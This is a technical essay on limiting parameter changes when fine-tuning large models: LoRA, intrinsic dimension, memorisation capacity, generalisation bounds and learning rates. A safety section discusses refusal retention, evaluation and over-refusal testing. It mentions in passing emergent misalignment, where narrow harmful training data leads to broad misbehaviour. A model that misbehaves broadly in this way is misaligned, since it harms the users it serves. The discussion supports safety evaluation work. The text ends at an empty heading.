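# Limiting how many parameters change when large models are fine-tuned on small datasets

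## What fine-tuning changes and how the change can be limited

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on new, usually narrower data. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on a few thousand clinical notes after the model has learned from trillions of words, or a developer might fine-tune it on examples of requests it should refuse. In full fine-tuning, any of a large model's billions of parameters may change. Engineers first looked for ways to change fewer of them because full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory and storage. But changing fewer parameters also affects what a model learns from a small dataset, what it memorises, and how much of its earlier behaviour it keeps, including its refusals of harmful requests.

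The trainable parameters are the numbers that training may change, and all the others are frozen. The update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

### One weight matrix

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, or list of numbers, and multiplies that vector by one matrix after another. Each multiplication has the form y = Wx. If x and y both have 4,096 numbers, W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly the j-th number in x counts towards the i-th number in y. A model with eight billion parameters has a couple of hundred matrices of roughly this size. Some belong to attention modules, which move information between positions in the text, and others to MLP modules, which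 work on each position separately.

During training, a loss function measures how bad the model's prediction was. Calculus then gives, for every entry of W, the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry rose slightly. These rates form a matrix of the same shape as W, called the gradient, and training moves W a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical essay published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains that the gradient for a single token is the input vector multiplied by the vector of errors at the output, one column times one row. Each token therefore pushes W in one simple direction. But the direction differs across thousands of tokens, and common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each entry separately, so the total change to W can be complicated even with a modest amount of data.

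### Where the training signal comes from

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. For a prompt x and a given answer y, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the next token. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answer, a program or a judge scores it with a reward R(y), and training follows the gradient

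$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\right]$$

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares these two formulas by how much information each training signal carries. Supervised training on a 300-token answer teaches the model to reproduce all 300 tokens, including incidental phrasing, because nothing in the data marks which tokens matter for the task. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. If this difference is all that matters, reinforcement learning should need far less capacity in the weights.

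Even with the same trainable parameters, supervised fine-tuning can store more about its training examples than reinforcement learning does. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) compared the two on three-digit addition, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (a small open model) and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers per prompt and compares their rewards. Both runs ended at about 94 to 96% accuracy, but the supervised run stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and the GRPO run about 57. GRPO still stored some because, when the model already writes the right answer often, each rewarded sample contains that answer in full. In a separate task, they planted random two-digit codes among the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the codes' bits and GRPO stored none, since the model almost never guessed a code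 and so almost never earned a reward for one.

### Low-rank updates

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. A rank-1 matrix is the product of one column and one row. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the column and row together contain 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, and their product fills all 16,777,216 entries. So a rank-1 update generally changes every weight in the matrix, but in a very constrained way. It adds a multiple of one fixed vector (the column) to the output, and the multiple depends on how far the input points along one fixed direction (the row). A rank-r update is a sum of r such products.

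Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, turned this into the method that most later work uses. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The original matrix W stays frozen, and the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in its place, where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Only A and B are trainable, so the cost for one matrix is r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

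| Update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Trainable numbers | Share of the matrix | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% | 4,096 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% | 16 |
| Sparse, 32 chosen entries in each row | 131,072 | 0.78% | 4,096 |

At rank 2,048, A and B together contain as many numbers as W, so training them instead of W no longer reduces the number of trained parameters. Ranks used in practice are much lower. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the guide to its fine-tuning service, gives 32 as the default rank.

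Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Random numbers in both would disturb every adapted matrix before training began. If both were zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each factor contains the other factor. With only B at zero, B changes on the first step, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero. Thinking Machines Lab found that dividing by r makes the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank.

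After training, one can add (α/r)BA to W and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues report that a rank-4 update to two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, cut the file saved per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Earlier work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of trainable parameters that comes close to full fine-tuning's score, had given them reason to expect that training so few parameters would be enough.

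### Sparse and tied updates

A sparse update changes only selected entries of the weights. In practice, one fixes a mask of ones and zeros with the shape of W and multiplies the gradient by it before each step. A sparse update need not have low rank. Suppose training may change only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal of the matrix. That is half as many numbers as a rank-1 update needs, yet the update can have rank 4,096, because each entry connects a different input number to a different output number.

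Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning in which every parameter was free to change. They found that between 68.5 and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. The updates still had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. When they repeated the training with a mask that let only the previously changed weights move, they got nearly the same model.

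How sparse these updates are depends on rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a single step must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's magnitude to register, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Reinforcement learning uses small learning rates, so many of its steps are lost to rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in the 32-bit copy of the weights kept during one GRPO run, only 0.54% were unchanged after an update. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which accounts for rounding, still finds a contrast with supervised training, with 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. This sparsity was observed in the stored weights after training, which is different from limiting beforehand how many weights can change.

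Tying makes several parts of the model use the same trainable parameters. For 32 matrices of the size above, separate rank-1 updates need 32 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, while one shared column and row need 8,192 in total. Every matrix still changes, and the gradient for each shared number is the sum of the gradients from all the places that use it. Tying can also be restricted, for instance to neighbouring layers, or applied to something much smaller than a column and a row. Morris and colleagues got below the minimum number of trainable parameters that ordinary LoRA allows by sharing a short trained vector across modules.

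### Parameter count, capacity and size of change

A small dataset makes overfitting likely. A model overfits when it fits the training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples than a less closely fitted model would. The usual sign is that the loss on held-out examples starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. A model can also memorise training data without overfitting. For example, it can store a customer's phone number exactly, which is a privacy problem, and still handle new customers as well as before.

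Training fewer parameters may leave less room to memorise. This room can be measured as capacity, the amount of information an update can store, in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define the capacity of a whole model as the most information about its training data that it can hold after training, across all possible datasets. They measure it with random tokens, which general knowledge cannot help predict, and find about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

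Tan and colleagues applied the method to LoRA. Each of their training sequences has 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in all. If the trained model's probabilities can be used to compress a sequence to 200 bits, the update has stored the other 504. They add up the stored bits over the dataset and enlarge the dataset until the total stops growing. On a model of 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter and LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4, depending largely on which matrices it was applied to. With about 37,000 parameters each, a LoRA update on the MLP matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on the attention matrices stored 2.03. Prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors and leaves all the matrices unchanged, stored 0.19 bits per parameter with almost the same number of parameters.

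At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 update to the example matrix could hold about 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes, and the rank-16 update about 32 kilobytes. These figures are rough because they apply a rate measured on small models to a large one, and short training won't reach them. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier work on synthetic biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after seeing each fact 100 times.

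Studies agree that total storage increases with rank, but they disagree about storage per parameter. Tan and colleagues measured more storage per parameter at rank 16 than at rank 1, whereas *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient. I suspect the difference comes from the methods, because a fixed set of facts may not use all the capacity of a large update.

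The size of the change is also separate from the number of parameters trained. Doubling α while A and B stay the same doubles the update without adding a parameter, and full fine-tuning for ten steps at a tiny learning rate may hardly change the model. One can measure size in the weights, for instance with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared differences), or in behaviour, with the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence on the new task determines how much a model forgets of its other abilities, and that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because they tend to settle on solutions close to the original model. If they are right, training few parameters protects old behaviour only to the extent that it also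 keeps the KL divergence small, which it is not guaranteed to do.

### Small datasets that bear on safety

A safety-trained model is one that already refuses harmful requests and behaves as its developer intends. A small dataset, from a few hundred to a few thousand examples, can bear on that behaviour in two rather different ways. Sometimes changing it is the purpose. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, because the training that had made those models good at mathematics and code had also made them less safe. In other cases safety is nowhere in the data. An insurer might train a safety-trained model on 500 claims with the assessor's summary of each. Nobody there wants the model's refusals to change, but the same weights produce both the summaries and the refusals. (Narrow data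 can also be harmful in itself, as with the insecure code that leads to emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples.)

To check whether a model is still safe after fine-tuning, evaluators send it harmful requests and count how often it complies. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use the 310 policy-violating queries in the StrongREJECT test set, along with BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. A second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judges the answers. They define the safety score as the share of answers judged harmful, but in their plots a higher score means a safer model, so readers have to check which way such scores run. They don't test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, so a good score applies only to plain requests.

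A model that refuses every request would pass that test perfectly, so evaluators also need to count how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer or which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Tests of general ability don't replace this count. Xue and Mirzasoleiman check ability with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming tasks, sampling eight answers per question and averaging the share that are correct. Those tests would show whether a model had lost its ability to reason or had begun to refuse requests indiscriminately, but they probably wouldn't show that it now refuses to answer a nurse asking about a lethal dose, because a geometry problem doesn't resemble a harmful request.

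## Tuning RoBERTa with 200 parameters

The MRPC dataset has about 3,700 training examples, each a pair of sentences labeled by whether they mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, has about 355 million parameters. Fine-tuning that many parameters on so few examples usually works without special precautions, even though it seems likely to cause overfitting. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) tried to explain why. They found that training about 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. This result encouraged Hu and colleagues to try LoRA a year later.

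### Training along a few random directions

The method comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018), which begins with the toy problem of choosing 1,000 numbers so that the first 100 sum to 1, the next 100 sum to 2, and so on, until the last 100 sum to 10. These ten sums are the only constraints. From any solution, one can still move in 990 independent directions without changing any sum, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

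For a neural network nobody can find this number by algebra, but an experiment can estimate it. One picks d random directions in the space of all D parameters and lets training move the weights only along those:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

Here θ_0 is the starting weights, which in fine-tuning are those of the pretrained model. P is a random projection, in the simplest case a table with D rows and d columns that is drawn once and never trained. θ_d holds the d trainable numbers, which start at zero, so training starts from the pretrained model. Each column of P is a direction in the full weight space, and each trainable number sets how far the weights move along one column. Each training step computes the ordinary gradient for all D weights and multiplies it by the transpose of P, which gives the slope of the loss along each of the d directions.

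A random subspace can contain a solution because solutions are plentiful. In a room, a random line almost always crosses a random plane, though it almost never crosses another random line. The toy problem's solutions form a flat 990-dimensional surface, which a random subspace will almost surely meet if it has 10 dimensions and miss if it has 9. Li and colleagues trained at many values of d and first found solutions at exactly 10. A real network's solutions don't form a flat surface, so the same procedure gives only an estimate.

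Training 200 numbers this way can change every one of the model's 355 million weights, and the update to each matrix generally has full rank. The restriction fixes the pattern of the change, except for 200 adjustable amounts.

### A projection too large to store

For RoBERTa-Large and d = 1,000, the table P would have 355 billion entries. At four bytes each, that is 1.42 terabytes for the projection alone. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which computes the product of P and θ_d without ever writing P down. It replaces the random table with a chain of cheap operations, M = HGΠHB, which act on the trainable vector from right to left:

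1. B flips the sign of each number at random.
2. H, a Hadamard matrix, mixes the numbers. For two numbers a and b it gives a + b and a − b. Repeating this on pairs across a longer vector turns every output into a signed sum of all the inputs.
3. Π shuffles the results.
4. G multiplies each one by its own random draw from a normal distribution.
5. H mixes them again.

The result is much like multiplying by a random table. One pass produces only as many outputs as inputs, so the method stacks independent copies, roughly 350,000 in this example, until every weight has an output. Storage grows with D, rather than with D times d as for the full table, and computing time grows with D log d. For a network of 60 million parameters, with d at 1% of that, Li and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for one forward and backward pass through Fastfood and estimated 4,400 seconds for the full table.

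Fastfood is still slow by current standards. In *GPart*, Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026) assign every weight in the model at random to one of d groups, and all the weights in a group share one trainable number. This extends tying across the whole model, regardless of layer. In their setup, training with Fastfood took about 60% longer than with this method.

A plain random projection also treats all layers alike, although some may matter more for a given task. The layer-aware variant, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call structure-aware intrinsic dimension or SAID, gives each layer i its own trainable scale λ_i:

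$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\, P(\theta_{d-m})_i$$

The m scales, one for each layer, count toward the d trainable parameters. With d = 200 and 24 layers, for example, 24 parameters set how strongly each layer changes and the other 176 set the pattern of the changes.

### What the measurements found

For each model and dataset, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained 100 times with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. They looked for d_90, the smallest d that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. This count includes the classification head, the small new layer that turns the model's output into a yes or no. Mandica and colleagues leave the head out of their counts, so their numbers are smaller than they would be under the 2020 definition.

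The second dataset, QQP, has about 363,000 pairs of questions, each labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. RoBERTa is based on BERT, a Google model.

| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
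| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

QQP has almost a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, but RoBERTa-Large needed less than four times as many parameters for it, and RoBERTa-Base needed no more with the layer-aware method. If the trainable parameters were storing individual examples, the number needed should have grown far more.

An earlier experiment shows how many parameters it can take to memorise examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and it needed about 750 parameters to reach the 90% mark. They then shuffled the labels, so the network could only get them right by memorising them. It needed 190,000 parameters for 50,000 images, and 90,000 for a subset of 5,000, which is only a little larger than MRPC. The comparison is loose, because those networks had no pretraining and chose among ten labels where MRPC has two. Still,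 the gap between 207 parameters and 90,000 is wide enough to suggest that RoBERTa was mostly not memorising its sentence pairs, and was more likely adjusting abilities it already had.

Measurements taken during pretraining support this reading. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base for 200,000 steps and measured d_90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d_90 fell throughout, although pretraining never used those tasks. The target for each checkpoint was 90% of its own full fine-tuning score, so later checkpoints generally reached a higher score with fewer parameters. d_90 was lower for easy tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, than for ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to make language models fail.

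The evidence on model size is weaker. Across published models from eight families, larger ones tended to have a lower d_90 on MRPC, and Morris and colleagues report a similar trend under reinforcement learning. But the models compared on MRPC also differ in their training data and methods, and Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to train one family at many sizes. The table also contains an exception, as the MRPC figure rises from 1,861 for BERT-Base to 2,493 for BERT-Large with the plain method, though it falls with the layer-aware one. In Li and colleagues' MNIST networks, which had no pretraining, the largest network had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. So if larger language models do need fewer trainable parameters, the likely reason is what they learn in pretraining.

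### The generalisation bound

Aghajanyan and colleagues also argue that a low intrinsic dimension explains why fine-tuned models do well on new examples. With d trained parameters and m training examples, they state that with high probability

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + O\big(\sqrt{d/m}\big)$$

where E_new is the error rate on new examples and E_train is the error rate on the training examples. The model's full size D does not appear.

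The argument is one about compression, and they take it from *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018). Suppose each trainable number can take r different values. Training can then end at only r^d different models, however many weights each of them has. Take one of these models. The chance that it looks better on m random training examples than it really is, by more than ε, is at most e^(−2mε²). Adding up that chance over all r^d models keeps the total below a small number δ as long as

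$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d \ln r + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, none of the models looks better than it is by more than ε, and that includes whichever one training happens to pick. The number format fixes r, so ln r disappears into the constant and √(d/m) remains. To rebuild the fine-tuned model one also needs the pretrained weights and the random seed for P, but they add nothing to the count because nobody chose them by looking at the fine-tuning data. (If the pretraining text contained the fine-tuning examples, this step would fail.)

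Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues point out in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021) that the 2018 argument covers only a compressed copy of a network, not the network itself. Subspace training avoids this problem because the trained model is already in compressed form. But full fine-tuning may end at weights that no small subspace contains, so the bound applies only to models trained inside the subspace, and most fine-tuned models are not.

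For d = 200 and m = 3,700, √(d/m) is about 0.23. If the hidden constant were 1, the error on new sentence pairs would be at most 23 percentage points above the training error, which is a loose but informative bound. But the constant is much larger than 1 with 32-bit numbers. In that case ln r is about 22 and the full expression for ε comes to 0.77, which is more than the 0.5 error from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no task. Rounding each trained number to 4 bits reduces ε to about 0.27, provided the model still works after the rounding.

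A rank-1 LoRA update to every matrix of an eight-billion-parameter model has about 2.6 million parameters, which is very few by the standards of ordinary practice. With d = 2.6 million and m = 1,000, √(d/m) is about 51. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. This argument therefore cannot rule out overfitting, but it doesn't show that such a model will overfit.

The paper's empirical evidence for the link is a correlation. Across the pretraining checkpoints, those with a lower d_90 had higher held-out accuracy and a smaller gap between training and held-out accuracy. But later checkpoints are better models, and they would probably do better on both measures even if intrinsic dimension played no part.

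### How lenient 90% is

The figure of 200 depends heavily on the threshold, which is 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. Mandica and colleagues report that RoBERTa-Base scores 87.8 on MRPC with full fine-tuning and 72.5 when only the classification head is trained. The threshold would then be 79.0, and a run could reach it by closing about two fifths of the gap between the two scores, which would be a disappointing result for most uses.

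Li and colleagues chose 90% because when they required a score indistinguishable from full training, the number of parameters needed varied widely and sometimes came close to the full count. Near the top of the curve, a tiny change in accuracy greatly changes how many parameters are needed to reach the required score.

The threshold also depends on the score that full training reaches. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet, a stronger type of image network than the older LeNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The same ResNet needed 1,000 to 2,000 parameters to reach 90% of LeNet's score and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that this effect favors small datasets. Full fine-tuning usually scores worse on a small dataset, which lowers the threshold and therefore d_90. Task difficulty may not explain all of the difference between 207 for MRPC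 and 774 for QQP.

Even with a fixed threshold, a random subspace gives only an upper limit on how many parameters a task needs, because a better choice of directions may need fewer. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), small networks pruned to their largest weights and then trained further often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random-subspace training needed. In the same experiments, the crossing point could shift with the optimiser and the learning rate.

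In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the required d without running the whole series of trainings. They started from the premise that the loss around a solution typically rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, so a subspace has to get only the steep ones right. When they varied only the direction of the solution in synthetic problems, keeping the steepness and the distance to the solution fixed, the required d changed by as much as a factor of 37. Two tasks on the same model could therefore have very different intrinsic dimensions even if both required equally large changes to the weights. The researchers explicitly do not claim that a few thousand numbers suffice for every large network.

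### Measurements on newer models

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA as the projection because random projections over all the weights are hard to train in larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, keeping the problems the same but changing the form of the training answers. They varied LoRA's rank and which matrices it adapted to find the smallest update that reached a fixed training accuracy.

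| Form of the training answers | Gemma-3 1B, millions of parameters | Gemma-3 4B, millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A program that an interpreter runs | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| Explanation of one or two sentences | 1.03 | 3.92 |
| Unrestricted explanation by a larger Gemma model | 7.34 | 2.05 |
| Equations only | 31.45 | 532.81 |
| Final answer only | 119.38 | 5,246.16 |

(The last figure exceeds the size of the model because LoRA at full rank has more parameters than the matrices it adapts.)

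These numbers are thousands of times larger than 207, but they don't contradict it. The smallest update in the series was already a rank-1 LoRA on two attention matrices per layer, so the method could not have produced a figure in the hundreds. Writing out solutions is also a harder task than answering yes or no. The comparison shows that intrinsic dimension depends on both the model and the dataset. The 4B model needed over 3,000 times as many parameters to learn bare answers as to learn programs for the same problems. Answer forms with a lower intrinsic dimension also gave better accuracy on test problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the 4B model and 0.75 on the 1B model. These correlations hardly changed when the threshold moved from 90% to 80% or 70%.

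Wrong answers had much the same effect as shuffled labels. When half of the short explanations led to a wrong result, the 4B model needed 2,730 million parameters, up from 3.92 million. This matters for small datasets, because a few hundred carelessly labelled examples may require a much larger update than the task itself does.

The table only partly supports Prasad and colleagues' conclusion that larger models compress good explanations more efficiently. The 4B model needed fewer parameters than the 1B model for the unrestricted explanations but more for the other four forms. It also had to reach 63.0% training accuracy, while the 1B model had to reach only 24.3%, so the two columns show the parameters needed for different levels of accuracy.

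### Newer bounds count bits

A bound is vacuous if it allows an error rate no better than guessing. Theorists have tightened the 2020 bound by counting the bits in the final update instead of its parameters. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Lotfi and colleagues combined subspace training with quantisation, which rounds each trained number to a few bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) added LoRA and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, though for pretraining from scratch. LoRA without the random subspace still gave vacuous bounds on how often the model's top guess for the next token was wrong.

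*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended generalization bounds to models with 70 billion parameters by counting each token as a data point, whereas earlier work had counted each document. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that such bounds can hold for a heavily compressed version of a model, such as LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits, but not for the model people use.

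For LoRA with random factors, *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves a bound on the gap between training and test performance that grows as √(r/N), for rank r and N examples. Keeping the same guarantee at a higher rank would therefore require proportionally more data. The paper also constructs a case in which the gap matches the bound up to constants.

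The closest match to current practice comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They bound the accuracy of billion-parameter models after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If C is the size of the compressed update in bits, m the number of training prompts and n the number of sampled answers per prompt, the true accuracy falls short of the measured training accuracy by at most

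$$\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This argument replaces d ln r in the earlier one with C ln 2 and adds a term for the randomness of the model's answers. With 7,500 prompts, many answers per prompt and 95% confidence, it limits the gap between performance on the training prompts and on new prompts to about 7 percentage points for an update of 100 bits and about 68 for an update of 10,000 bits.

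The formula depends only on the size of the final update, so the search for that update can be any size. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary LoRA model first, then trained a second model, with far fewer trainable parameters, to imitate it token by token. The small updates kept 84 to 97% of the larger ones' performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy and was higher than the original model's accuracy in all four.

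The guarantee covers only the reward used in the formula, and only new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. A bound on mathematics accuracy, for example, gives no assurance about refusals. For a different kind of prompt, Zhu and colleagues note that using a separate labelled test set removes the compression term and leaves only ordinary sampling error. With a little over 300 harmful requests, as in the StrongREJECT set, that error is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of how many parameters the update contains.

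## LoRA at ranks 1 to 512 and the size of the dataset

People who fine-tune with LoRA usually train millions of parameters. With that many, the generalisation bounds give no information unless someone compresses the update afterwards, so experiments are needed to measure how much such an update learns from a given dataset. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran a long series of experiments for *LoRA Without Regret* to find out when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The results also matter for small datasets, because an update with enough capacity to learn everything useful in a dataset may also be able to learn what isn't useful.

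### Loss curves at each rank

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512. One of the models was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP modules. They trained on Tulu3, a broad collection of instructions with answers, and OpenThoughts3, which contains long worked solutions to reasoning problems. Each run made a single pass through its data. They compared runs by supervised loss because it gives cleaner curves than scores on sampled answers.

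With full fine-tuning and with high-rank LoRA, each doubling of the number of steps lowered the loss by about the same amount. Lower ranks followed the same curve at first and then fell behind it, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept improving, but less per step than high ranks did. Each published curve combines several runs, because it shows the lowest loss at every step across all the learning rates tried. The researchers think lower ranks fall behind because the update runs out of capacity. If so, a run on a small dataset usually ends before that point, and LoRA reaches about the same loss as full fine-tuning while using less memory. But this also means that a low rank may not keep the model from fitting its examples too closely.

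Raising the rank did not fix LoRA's weaker performance at large batch sizes. The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients are averaged in each training step. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, by about the same amount at every rank. This is probably because training the product BA works less well than training W directly. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank over time, and both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports a similar pattern at ranks from 32 to 256. In its tests on 25,000 to 200,000 mathematics examples, larger batches did less harm on larger datasets. It therefore makes sense to start with a small batch when there are only 1,000 examples.

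### The learning rate

Using one learning rate throughout would have changed the result of the comparison. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models trained on Tulu3 gave a factor of 9.8. LoRA's best rate varied by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512 and was somewhat lower at rank 1.

Rank matters so little here because LoRA's update is a sum of r products of a column and a row, divided by the rank, r. The products are all initialized in the same way, so the expected change on the first step is the same for each, and their average does not depend on how many there are. The early learning curves at different ranks were so alike that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank. Dividing by r may cause problems at high ranks, though. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites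 earlier work in which it made the gradients collapse at large ranks, and dividing by √r instead corrected this.

Thinking Machines Lab had no good explanation for the factor of ten. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, trace it to how LoRA is initialised. In full fine-tuning of a square matrix with n columns, an optimiser like Adam moves each of the n weights in a row by about the learning rate η. If the effects of these moves all add up, the output changes by about ηn. To keep that change the same size as n grows, η has to shrink as 1/n. In the usual LoRA set-up, A is random, B is zero and the product is divided by r. The output then changes by roughly η through B alone, plus η²n once A and B both change, so η has to shrink only as 1/√n. For n = 4,096, 1/√n is 64 times 1/n, although unknown constants make the real ratio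 different.

They then swapped the starting values, making B random and A zero, and left out the division by r. In theory, LoRA's learning rate should then also scale as 1/n, and in most of their models the best rate matched that of full fine-tuning. So the factor of ten comes from the starting values and the scaling, not from low rank alone. Their proof covers a single layer, a single example and a simplified Adam. It also implies that the ratio between the two rates should grow with the width of the model, but the fit to 14 models showed no such growth. However, doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 should change the ratio by a factor of only 1.4, which a coarse sweep could easily miss.

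For small datasets, the best learning-rate multiple may be higher than 10. Because B starts at zero, changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, so LoRA learns slowly at first. Thinking Machines Lab has preliminary evidence that a multiple of about 15 works better in runs of under about 100 steps. Three passes over 1,000 examples with a batch size of 32 take fewer steps than that. The lab's later *LoRA Primer* provides a function that calculates the multiple for a given model, but the function still returns 10 at present. The primer also warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

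*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how a badly chosen learning rate made LoRA look weaker and less reliable than it was on a safety task, in which a model classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In the first test, with 15 runs per method, LoRA scored about two percentage points below full fine-tuning, and the comparison was inconclusive. A follow-up used learning rates chosen separately for each method on validation data. LoRA then scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which were equivalent within a margin of one point. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

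The same mistake probably affects much of the published research. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. They then tuned nine of these versions and ordinary LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best results for all ten were within 1 to 2% of each other, even though the inventors of some versions had reported gains of more than 30%.

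### Attention matrices and MLP matrices

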